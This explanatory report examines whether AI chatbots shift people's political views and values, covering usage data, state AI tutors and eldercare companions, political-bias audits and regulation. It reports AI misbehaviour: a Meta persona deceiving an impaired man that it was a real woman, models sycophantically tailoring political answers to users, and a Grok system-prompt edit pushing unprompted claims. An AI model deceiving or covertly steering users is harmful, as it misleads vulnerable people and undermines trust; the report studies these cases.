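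According to the same analysis, Facebook executives used to say that political content made up about 6% of what users saw in their feeds. Under the broad definition, politics may be about as common on Claude as it was on Facebook, if Facebook defined political content similarly. But people use it differently on Claude, where nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, more than a fifth produced an analysis or summary, and 3% ended in advice or a recommendation.

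Political use also rises sharply around elections. In eight states that held primaries in May, the political share of conversations grew by about a fifth relative to 22 states that voted later. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on the day of the November midterms, about 10% of US conversations touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting. The election share was about ten times its level in the October report. Around the 2024 presidential election, Anthropic had put election-related conversations at less than 1% of use.

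Most people wanted information on that day too, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. On judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Voters in such contests often have no firm opinion and little news coverage to go on, so they would be the least likely to resist a slanted answer.

A person who has three conversations a day with an assistant, and brings up politics as often as the average American did in the October sample, would have 168 conversations over eight weeks. Nine or ten of them would touch on politics, policy or social issues, and about one would concern an election. If ordinary use is anything like this, most people in a trial that lasts weeks would talk about politics with the assistant only a little, which may be part of the reason that such trials find so little political change. Some users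 talk about politics every day, though, and others never do.

Claude's users are also a small and particular group. Epoch AI, a research organisation, and the pollster Ipsos found in three surveys in March and April 2026 that between 3.0% and 4.4% of US adults had used Claude in the past week. Its most common uses are business tasks and homework. People who talk to Meta AI inside WhatsApp may raise politics more or less often than Claude's users do, and we can't tell which from Anthropic's records. Across products, news use is fairly widespread. In the US, 13% of adults get news from chatbots, and Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that one in five UK adults use AI tools to keep up with the news.

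### Values in conversations that are not about politics

Personal questions can involve competing values even when they aren't political. If a daughter asks whether to move her father into a care home or give up her job to look after him, answering her means weighing duty to family against independence and achievement, which are competing values in Schwartz's circle. A chatbot that routinely encouraged people to put themselves first would be taking a side. The dilemma experiment by Rahman and colleagues found a brief shift of this kind.

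Conversations like hers appear to be common. Of the companion users in the Elon survey, 53% had turned to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, 50% had used it to talk through personal problems or feelings, and 31% had used it to work out how to deal with a major family issue. In the same group, 26% had used it to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs and 11% to explore whom or what to vote for, or about 7% and 3% of all adult internet users.

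The contrast between public affairs and private life is less clear among chatbot users in general. Pew found that 27% of these users get news from chatbots and 20% use them for emotional support or advice. Pew's figures are shares of people and Anthropic's are shares of conversations, so combining them cannot show which kind of talk takes up more time. Even so, the 0.51% of conversations about elections does not measure how often values come up.

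The children's figures have the same limitation. Schoolwork was reportedly the most common purpose in Ofcom's survey, given by 53% of child users, and a history essay can involve questions of justice or national loyalty as easily as a conversation about a friend can. When schools supply their own AI tutors, pupils get additional exposure that they did not choose.

### Exposure and influence

A survey can show that someone asked a chatbot about a ballot measure, but not what the chatbot answered or whether the person believed the answer. These figures help estimate the share of people exposed, but not the other two terms in the formula for the average shift.

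Users' own judgements don't fill the gap either. Pew found that 58% of chatbot users think chatbots make them better informed. Some of them will have learned something true, but others may only feel better informed, as they would after becoming confident of something false. People also can't report a change in their views that they haven't noticed.

Comparing users with non-users does not show whether AI changed people's values or beliefs either, because the two groups may have differed already. Adults under 30 are the heaviest users, and they differ from older adults on many questions for reasons unrelated to AI. People who talk to a chatbot when they are lonely were often lonely beforehand. If companion users trusted other people less than average, the survey could not show whether using a companion had lowered their trust or whether they had started using one because they already distrusted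 people.

The likely effect of AI use on a person's views also depends on what it replaces. An hour with a companion might replace an hour of television, an argument with a brother or nothing in particular. Kotran argues that chatbots could moderate public debate by drawing people away from polarizing feeds and towards better sources. That would require people to ask a chatbot instead of scrolling, rather than in addition to it, and usage totals do not distinguish the two.

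A single survey also covers only one point in a relationship with a chatbot that may last years. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on companions, considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, including a chatbot's ability to adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance. A child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends might never receive an objectionable reply and still come to rely on the chatbot to decide what is fair. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same children over time and know what the chatbot had told them.

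## Deployments in schools and in the care of older people

Pupils and older people in public programmes often talk to an AI system that someone else chose for them. A ministry may choose a tutor for every classroom, or a state agency may give companion devices to people who live alone, and using the system may be part of a lesson or care routine. This could raise two terms in the formula for the average shift. The share of people exposed grows because the system reaches people who would not have sought one out. The effect on each person may also grow, because being chosen by a school or agency gives the system's answers some authority. Young children also have little practice in doubting confident explanations, and isolated older people have few people to check them with.

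However, use can fall well short of what was announced. The evaluations published so far have mostly measured loneliness and learning in school subjects, not opinions or values.

### Estonia's national learning app

Estonia's AI Leap started in 2025 and takes its name from Tiger Leap, the programme that put computers into every Estonian school in the 1990s. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, a case study for public servants, the pilot year covered all 154 of the country's upper secondary schools, roughly 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11, and about 4,900 teachers.

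The pupils' app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for education. If a pupil asks for an essay about Greek gods, ordinary ChatGPT writes one, but the Estonian app first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as helping a pupil plan and prompting them to catch their own mistakes. The programme continuously tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it where it falls short.

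Several parties share control of the app. GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* reports that the education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI tailored it together, while OpenAI supplies the underlying model. The Estonian side can change how the app tutors, but a slant in that model could reach pupils unless somebody tested for it. The criteria that Apolitical describes all concern tutoring, so an app could meet every one and still give a one-sided account of the Soviet period.

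The designers of the app, a national tutor, also intend it to change some of pupils' beliefs. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation that advises governments on digital services, says the app puts more weight on learning skills than the country's knowledge-heavy schools do. Those skills include "learning beliefs" such as the growth mindset, the view that ability can improve with effort. Few parents would object to that aim, and the programme is open about it.

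Pupils got access in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 of the 20,000 pupils had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, which is less than a fifth of all the pupils. In May, the education minister told Politico that about half of all the pupils were using it (Fintech Baltic, 2026), though "using" may not have meant weekly use. Neither figure shows how long pupils spent on it. Apolitical adds that the programme lets teachers and pupils decide how much to use the app, and does not try to increase use for its own sake.

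Even so, in a spring 2026 survey of 880 teachers, 68% said they had directed pupils to use AI applications (TIHüpe, 2026). These applications were not necessarily the national app. TIHüpe is the Estonian name of both the programme and the body that runs it.

Compulsory use can shift a population's attitudes much more than optional use, even if the app is no more persuasive. Suppose weekly use moved an attitude by 0.2 SD and half of that shift lasted. With 19% of pupils using the app weekly, the average across the two year groups would move by about 0.02 SD. If every pupil had to use it weekly, the average would move by 0.1 SD.

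Estonian pupils can get answers from sources other than the state-backed AI. In ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*, the programme's head, Ivo Visak, worried about competing with "a device in your pocket that answers everything". A survey of 182 pupils supports this concern, as one of the responses TIHüpe lists is that ordinary ChatGPT is better.

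But ordinary ChatGPT is not a very independent alternative to an app that runs on it. The programme also gave teachers free premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and 71% of teachers had activated theirs by March. A pupil who checks the app's answer with ChatGPT on a phone and then asks a teacher who used ChatGPT to prepare the lesson may have consulted three sources with the same slant.

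The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* set out a plan to add 38,000 pupils to the programme in September 2026, including some in vocational schools. In November, a notice from Eurydice, a European network that describes national education systems, reported that the expansion was taking place.

### El Salvador's agreement to use Grok

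El Salvador's plan is much larger and reaches younger children. In December 2025 xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, announced that it would deploy its model Grok to over one million pupils in more than 5,000 public schools over two years. Carranza (2026) reports in *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* that the wider reform had spread from a pilot in 171 schools to more than 1,000 by September 2026. President Nayib Bukele wants it in every public school within 18 months.

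The two sides do not seem to be counting the same pupils. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) gives a target of about 500,000 pupils, half of xAI's figure. A related World Bank (2026) programme serves grades 2 to 11, so its youngest pupils would be seven or eight.

Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*, describes a digital platform that supports ordinary lessons. The tutor can set exercises, answer questions, repeat explanations and adapt to each pupil's level. It is hard to tell how much of this Grok provides, because *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) names two other partners, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, without explaining what each partner supplies.

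It is also unclear who writes the tutor's instructions. In its announcement, xAI promises tutoring aligned with the curriculum and says it will develop the system with the government, but it does not specify who can change the instructions or who would check a change. In such a system, one edit to the instructions could reach every school on the same day.

In June 2026, 1,198 pupils in the pilot took PISA for Schools, which allows comparison with international averages, and scored about the same as the 2022 averages for Germany and Sweden. These scores are weak evidence about the tutors. Bukele said that the 171 schools were not a representative sample, because the government had picked schools with adequate buildings, internet access and a willing community. The schools also received teacher training and other support, and El Salvador in English (2026) reports that teacher attendance rose.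 Minero puts the pilot's length at a little over a year, so it began before xAI announced its agreement, and Grok may have contributed little or nothing to the scores.

None of these accounts gives the number of hours pupils spend with an AI tutor. For studying value drift, this gap matters more than the doubts about the test scores, because nobody can estimate pupils' exposure from the number of schools.

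If the programme did reach a million pupils, they would make up about a sixth of the country's population, so a shift of 0.1 SD in their views would at first move the national average by less than 0.02 SD. But every year another group of school leavers would carry the shift into adult life. If the shift lasted and schools kept using a system with the same slant, the national shift would approach the full 0.1 SD over several decades, even if people who were already adults when the programme began never changed their views.

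### Tutors that pupils barely use

Experience in the United States suggests that making an AI tutor available achieves little by itself. LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* describes Amira, a reading tutor that listens to children read aloud. One mother in New Mexico found that her son refused to start and that Amira made her daughter define "usually" when the girl knew the meaning and had only stumbled over the letters.

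Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research centre at Stanford University, told LA School Report that the biggest finding on AI tutors is that "the take-up is very low". The chief executive of Amira, which makes an AI reading tutor, replied that many independent teams had found positive effects. Both could be right, because a tutor can help the children who use it even if most hardly do.

Compulsory use can also be infrequent. New Mexico's education department required schools to use Amira three times a year to assess the literacy of their youngest pupils. Three reading tests a year give a system very little opportunity to affect a child's values or beliefs.

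A tool's influence on pupils' values depends on the subject it covers as well as the time they spend with it. The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence in Action in Latin America's Schools* (2026) reports that a mathematics tutor and a career coach have reached about 4,500 pupils in 85 schools in Lima, Peru. Career advice often touches on values, while a lesson on fractions rarely does. A coach that always put salary first, for example, would be teaching pupils to rank pay above their other values. The number of pupils reached doesn't show that the coach has far more scope than the tutor to influence values.

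### What the school evaluations measure

No published evaluation of these programmes appears to have measured pupils' political attitudes, moral judgements or values. The closest is a large randomised trial in Estonia, run by the University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI, with results due in late 2026. It combines standardised tests and pupils' chat logs with measures of motivation, persistence, learning strategies and self-regulation. The attitudes it measures are about learning. OpenAI is helping to evaluate an app built on its own model, which is a reason to open the data to other researchers.

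The researchers could also have measured pupils' values with little extra work. The values questionnaire in the European Social Survey has only 21 short items, and random assignment would have allowed a fair comparison of pupils' answers. Values are worth measuring because a change of curriculum has shifted students' political views in at least one country.

The lack of such results leaves open whether tutors change students' values. Any estimate for schools has to rely on experiments with adults, whose views are probably more settled.

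### Companion devices for older people

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a tabletop device with a lamp-like head that turns and lights up as it talks. It starts conversations itself, for example by suggesting a walk or asking how the user slept. The New York State Office for the Aging announced in 2022 that it would give ElliQ to more than 800 older people.

In August 2023 the agency reported that the programme had reduced loneliness by 95% and that users interacted with the device more than 30 times a day, six days a week. That is over 9,000 interactions a year, although one interaction may be only a reminder to drink water.

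Neither figure comes from an independent source. The device records its own use, and the agency was reporting on a programme it paid for. There was no comparison group, so the loneliness result could partly reflect attention from a public agency or people's tendency to praise a gift, rather than the effect of ElliQ. The 95% is probably the share of users who reported feeling less lonely, which is a much weaker claim than a 95% fall in loneliness. The figures also predate the generative AI version that Intuition Robotics introduced in 2024. Conversations before then relied more on prepared material, so the device was less likely to produce unscripted opinions.

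Hyodol, South Korea's best-known AI device for older people, is a soft doll that speaks like a young grandchild, reminds its owner to take medicine and can alert a care worker if it detects no movement. Local governments give it to older people who live alone. The maker says more than 10,000 are in use.

Lee, Nam and colleagues (2023), in *Socially Assistive Humanoid Robots*, studied the Hyodol doll's effects on depression and health-related quality of life among isolated older people with low incomes. These are sensible outcomes for a care programme, but they do not show whether the doll's owners came to trust its judgement or changed their minds about anything.

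The numbers deployed are small compared with the older population, as the table shows. The shares for the two devices are rough calculations from census totals.

| Programme | Reach | Share of the group | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leap app, Estonia | 7,700 pupil accounts (March 2026) | About 39% of pupils in the pilot grades | Just under half of accounts weekly |
| AI tutors, El Salvador | Over 1,000 schools (September 2026) | About a fifth of public schools | Not reported |
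| ElliQ, New York State | Over 800 devices | About 0.02% of residents over 65 | Over 30 interactions a day |
| Hyodol, South Korea | Over 10,000 dolls | About 0.1% of residents over 65 | No comparable figure |

If ElliQ shifted some attitude of every user by a full standard deviation (SD), a very large effect, the average among older New Yorkers would move by about 0.0002 SD. These programmes are now too small to shift a population's attitudes, but the people in them could still change a great deal, and a future programme could be much larger.

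### Whether older people are easier to persuade

Visser and Krosnick (1998), in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, found that Americans were more susceptible to attitude change in early and late adulthood than in middle age. If the same pattern holds for conversations with AI, deployments in schools and eldercare would reach people whose attitudes change more easily than those of middle-aged adults. The study covered only adults, so it supports this claim better for older people than for pupils.

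The finding also concerns change at a given moment and doesn't show whether the change lasts. The panel surveys that Vaisey and Kiley analysed suggest that most adults drift back towards their settled views, so an older person may give way in a conversation and still vote as before.

There is little direct evidence on AI. Experiments on chatbot persuasion mostly recruit people through online panels, which few people with dementia are likely to join. The older adults who take part are used to computers, so their results may not apply to someone who has just received a talking doll.

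Studies of fraud provide some evidence on how cognitive impairment affects susceptibility to influence. *Correlates of Susceptibility to Scams in Older Adults Without Dementia* (James, Boyle and Bennett, 2014) found greater susceptibility among people with lower cognitive scores, less social support or lower well-being. Companion programmes seek out isolated people, so their users may be more suggestible than others of the same age even when their memory is sound. In 2025, Reuters and the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding sent phishing emails written by AI to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. However, the test had no younger comparison group, and clicking on a link is very different from changing an opinion.

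Age also brings some protection, because older people have more general knowledge to test a claim against (Brashier and Schacter, 2020, *Aging in an Era of Fake News*). Brashier and Schacter argue that cognitive decline alone cannot explain why older Americans shared more false news in 2016, and suggest that trust in other people and unfamiliarity with digital media also contributed. Practice could reduce the unfamiliarity, but trust may be harder to change, and a device that remembers details about its owner's grandchildren gives the owner a reason to trust it.

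In August 2025 Reuters reported the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey with cognitive impairment after a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", an AI persona created by Meta. It repeatedly told him it was a real woman, invited him to visit and gave him an address in New York. His wife and daughter tried to keep him at home, but he set out in the evening to catch a train, fell on the way and died of his injuries days later.

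The chat carried a label identifying the persona as AI, but this did not correct his belief. We can't estimate from a single death how often impaired users are misled. He also met the persona on an open social platform, where no care worker or agency had selected it.

### How the two settings compare

An Estonian pupil may use the app once a week and spread that use across a dozen subjects, whereas an ElliQ speaks to its owner many times a day, perhaps for years. The school programmes could still matter more for a population, because they cover whole age groups while many of their views are still forming.

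Pupils and older people also depend on AI in different ways. A pupil may need the tutor to finish an exercise. The Innovator cites press reports of experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands in which some pupils became so dependent on a language model that, once it was taken away, they did worse than classmates who had never used one. This loss of skill could make a pupil less able to check an answer, even if it doesn't change any particular belief. An older person may depend on a companion for reminders to take heart medicine and for the only voice they hear at home that day. That would make it harder to argue with the companion or give it up than to close an ordinary app.

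Pupils are more likely than isolated older people to hear views that compete with an AI system's claims. Classmates can compare the answers they were given, and a teacher who reads the same odd claim in thirty essays will probably notice. Companion programmes for older people choose participants because they lack company, and even a relative who phones every week may never hear about their conversations with the device.

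### What teachers, families and contracts can prevent

Institutions that deploy a system can also restrict it in ways that have no equivalent for an open app. Schools in Estonia had no legal basis for using AI applications in lessons, so pupils waited months for access until parliament changed the law. The programme also insisted that OpenAI not train its models on pupils' conversations, and that the app recognise warning signs in a chat and direct the pupil to Estonian support services. School heads are responsible for what happens in their schools, and Euronews (2026) reports that nine regional managers coordinate the work between schools.

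Parents' objections have also changed what a whole school district uses, whereas a parent who dislikes a companion app can at most remove it from one phone. When parents in New Mexico objected to how Amira stored recordings of children's voices, the state responded by letting districts use a different assessment. The schools in Las Cruces switched off the recordings, offered a paper test and dropped Amira's tutoring programme.

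They were objecting to data storage, however, which is much easier to discover than a slant in the answers. Each pupil sees different answers, and a parent who reads one reasonable reply cannot tell what the system emphasizes across ten thousand. The Estonian programme relies partly on its pupils. According to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*, its staff told an Irish parliamentary committee that they cannot guarantee complete accuracy and encourage pupils to evaluate the answers. Its head of communications added that "nobody knows what is the 'wise' use of AI". Seventeen-year-olds may be able to evaluate answers, but relying on pupils' judgment would be much less convincing for the youngest pupils in El Salvador.

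A ministry could do better by using the purchase contract to require the supplier to put the same few hundred questions on history, politics and family life to the system after every update, and to publish the answers for teachers and researchers to compare. Estonia already tests its app repeatedly for good tutoring, so testing it for balance too would mainly require agreement on what counts as a balanced answer.

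## Audits of which way the systems lean and who can change it

A slant can shift the average view of a population only if most of the systems people use lean the same way. About one in six American chatbot users uses Grok, judging by Pew's figures. If Grok pulled its users to the right and every other chatbot pulled theirs equally hard to the left, the net pull would still be to the left, but a third weaker than if Grok leaned left too. Many Grok users also use other chatbots, so the actual net pull is harder to calculate. Researchers audit which way each system leans by putting the same questions to several models and comparing the answers with one another or with people's survey answers.

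### How an audit places a model

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put 1,540 questions from Pew surveys to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each question, they calculated how far each model's answers were from those of Americans who lean Democratic and those who lean Republican. Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, reflects how many answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, for one set to match another. It runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers at opposite ends. The table applies it to an invented question about how important it is to cut carbon emissions.

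| | Very | Fairly | Not very | Not at all | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Democrats | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Republicans | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% | 0.30 |

The six models in the audit were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of all questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. A model with no lean would score about 50%. These percentages don't show how much closer the models were, so a model that was very slightly closer to Democrats on every question would score 100%.

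An audit's result also depends on which country's politics it uses for comparison. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an audit before Sweden's parliamentary election. Researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as an opinion piece or a social media post, on each of 107 issues. They classified just over 148,000 texts as for, against or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok departed from the others on migration, crime and gender. The middle in Sweden is well to the left of the middle in the United States on questions such as public health care, so the same answers could be rated centrist in a Swedish audit and left-leaning in an American one.

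The lean an audit finds also depends on the task. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked several models political questions that a user might ask. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question, while Gemini offered both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often on average. In October, however, the research studio Convovo told Grok and GPT to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%, according to *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

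Grok may have changed between the two tests. The tasks also differed, since the models chose a candidate in one and set out arguments in the other. The models searched the web before choosing, and Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and pages from X in 41%. So some of its lean may come from the sources it retrieves.

### Wording, forced choices and who is asking

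Auditors disagree about how much the wording of their questions matters. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave a popular political questionnaire to eight models in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted their scores considerably. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026) describes a test of 16 leading models in which rewording and reordering the questions hardly changed the results, and 15 of the models stayed on the left. Both results can be true if a model's general direction is stable but its exact position is not. In that case, an audit is a poor way to rank two models with similar scores.

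Many audits also force the models to choose. Convovo told the models not to hedge and tested them through the interface for software developers. The consumer apps declined to answer the same question, according to *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026), and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. But in later tests, simple prompts got the apps to recommend candidates too, and their picks largely matched the earlier ones. The apps' refusals may therefore hide a lean that could still affect their answers to less direct questions, such as which issues matter most in an election.

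*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) objects that a questionnaire records a preference even when the model would have refused to give one to a real user. It proposes using a five-turn conversation with growing pressure instead. Questionnaire answers may also fail to predict choices. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites research in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

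The largest complication is that models adapt to the person asking. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated 500 of the most partisan questions with an added clause in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models were closer to Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93%. The models may already have been answering as if to someone on the left. When asked to describe the person behind the questions without the added clause, they described a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of its own answers is not reliable evidence of how it produces them.

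People rarely tell a chatbot which party they support, so Timoneda wrote scripts in which users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Across 7,500 conversations with six systems, the pattern depended on the topic. On abortion, GPT agreed with every kind of user, Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone, and Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time, without adapting its position to theirs, and almost never answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave all users the same position; Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics.

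In these results, the systems' influence follows the two patterns from the averaging model. Most systems act as a common source that pulls everyone the same way on settled facts, while some reflect the user's own views back on contested questions. A single left–right score for each system doesn't show this difference.

### Expert opinion or a Western outlook

Some writers welcome AI systems moving many people's views in the same direction. In March 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued in the essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* that social media had moved influence from experts to the public, and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the passage with approval.

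The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, compared chatbots to American network television of the mid-1960s, when 90% of the sets in use at dinner time showed one of three newscasts. In one of his examples, an immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, and users on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok replied that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives, and other companies' models gave similar answers.

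John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried to quantify the idea later that March. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya describes his method. He took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, and had each chatbot discuss them several times with users simulated by language models. Half of these users had no stated politics, and half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. He matched users to chatbots using data from the pollster YouGov on which platforms partisans prefer. He then calculated each user's new opinion as 80% of the old one plus 20% of the chatbot's.

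GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged users towards the centre-left by similar amounts, and Grok nudged them towards the centre-right. Users with extreme views moved towards the centre on average, even when the chatbot had information about their politics.

Much of this narrowing comes from the weighting. Suppose the far left is at −100 and the far right at 100, and a chatbot always answers at −20. Each user moves a fifth of the way to that point, so a user at −80 moves to −68, a user at 0 to −4 and a user at 80 to 60. The spread of opinion falls by a fifth, whatever fixed position the chatbot takes. A sycophantic chatbot that went halfway to meet each user would cut the spread by a tenth. The simulation provides some evidence that chatbots don't fully adopt their users' views, but the size of the effect comes from the 20% weight that Burn-Murdoch assumed.

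James Rosen-Birch, an organisational scientist, objected in UnHerd (2026) that the research cited for this figure had tested chatbots that had been told to persuade, and that a language model playing a user is an unproven stand-in for a person. Experiments are needed to show how far people follow a chatbot's lean. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, disputes the left-right scale. The blogger exchanged messages with Burn-Murdoch and concluded that the survey questions had been picked to separate Democrats from Republicans, which put the "far left" end roughly where Barack Obama stood. On such a scale, moving away from the extreme may mean moving away from an ordinary party position.

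The case for convergence also rests on incentives. Burn-Murdoch argues that AI companies compete to offer accurate tools and risk lawsuits over harmful content, whereas social media companies profit from whatever holds attention. Kotran adds that developers build mainly for businesses such as law firms and banks, which need reliable facts. Researchers who study polarisation reply in the Miami Herald that social media companies did not set out to polarise anyone either. Facebook replaced its chronological feed with one sorted by popularity in 2009, and the need to sell advertising then drove polarisation. Companion apps also have less incentive to be accurate, because their customers are paying for company.

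According to Hvylya, Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says it rests mostly on his own extensive use of language models. He also grants that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that convergence could reduce the variety of views in a society.

Psychologist Morteza Dehghani's group at the University of Southern California reviewed studies of how language models handle different cultures. According to USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, the group concluded that the models often reflect "WHELM" perspectives, meaning Western, high-income, educated, liberal and male. On moral questions, the models tend to favour individual freedom and fairness over tradition, authority and community. In Schwartz's terms, they lean towards self-direction and universalism and away from conservation. Asking in another language only partly helps, because the models often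 still give American or European examples. Chatterjee likewise found that changing the language shifted a model's score without producing distinct cultural reasoning.

Both camps expect widely used models to pull people towards a shared outlook close to the views of educated Westerners. They disagree about whether this is good, partly because they have different questions in mind. Convergence is easier to defend on matters of fact than on values. Experts know better than most people whether vaccines cause autism, so a population that converged on their answer would be better informed. But they have no such authority on whether a daughter should follow her father's wishes about her career, and a model that treats independence as the sensible default passes on one culture's priorities as if they were expertise.

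Even a shared source of facts can shut out views that later prevail. Matthews recalls that the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith in 1961 for siding with the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation on buses in the South. A few years later, a reporter could say the same things on air without trouble.

### Who can change the lean

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, from baseball to sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Grok received before each exchange on X. One edit was enough to affect replies across the platform, without anyone retraining the model.

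Users noticed quickly because the claims were out of place. An instruction to cite one side's sources first, or to mention a policy's costs before its benefits, would have been much harder to spot. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot that brings up politics unprompted risks detection and loses users, so a company that wanted to steer opinion would have reason to be subtle.

The developer has the most control, because it trains the model. During one stage of training, people rank several answers to the same prompt from best to worst, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that would rank highly. Timoneda notes that these rankings involve many judgements about values. Developers write rules for these judgements, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, but raters also apply their own views, so a model can end up leaning one way without anyone intending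 it.

The platform that offers a model to the public can add a system prompt, a persona and filters that block or alter answers. Sometimes the developer and platform are the same company, as with Grok on X, but a companion app may rent a developer's model and add its own character. A purchaser such as an education ministry can negotiate its own version, as Estonia did for tutoring. The state can make demands of developers, platforms and purchasers through law or through what it agrees to buy. Outsiders usually can't tell whose choices produced a given answer, because companies disclose only part of the process.

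Early in 2026 Matthews wrote that even a model trained by Elon Musk's xAI did not end up with Musk's politics, but later evidence is less reassuring. Timoneda found that Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, while the newer Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. Together with the Swedish audit and the midterm test, this suggests that a developer can give a model a distinct political character, although none of the three shows whether xAI did so deliberately.

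### Rules on slant and manipulation

China requires public AI services to have a political slant. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers had to show that a model refused at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Political audits are therefore routine in China, but they check that models have the required slant. In December 2025 the internet regulator also proposed rules for AI that imitates a human personality, including a ban on emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions.

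In the United States, an executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It calls for "neutral, nonpartisan tools" (quoted in Schaul) and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be excluded. It permits an ideological judgement if the user asked for it or can readily see it. The order applies only to government purchases, so companies can still offer a slanted chatbot to everyone else. It could still affect the public versions, because adjusting one model for all customers may be cheaper than maintaining two. Schaul reports that Democrats fear the order will tilt AI to the right.

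The European Union regulates how AI systems influence people but does not require the systems to be neutral. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if they impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The act also bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, which could protect users of companion devices. A mild political slant would probably not count as significant harm, even if it reached millions of people, because the effect on each person would be small.

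None of these rules deals well with an unintended slant in a consumer product. China's rules target deviation from the official line, the American order targets deliberate bias in what the government buys, and the European ban applies only where there is demonstrable harm. Detecting an unintended slant is left mostly to outside auditors.

### What repeated audits could catch

An audit has to be repeated to show whether a system's lean has changed. Fortune (2025) reports that MIT researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily from July to November during the 2024 presidential campaign, collecting more than 16 million answers. Outsiders could use a record like this to date a change to within a day or so, then ask the company what it had altered.

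But an overall score would often miss the change. If an edit reversed the answers to 60 questions about one subject, the score for that subject would flip, while the average over 12,000 questions would move by only half a percentage point, little more than chance variation. Auditors therefore need to track subjects separately. They also need to ask about non-political subjects, because a purely political questionnaire would not have picked up Grok's replies about baseball.

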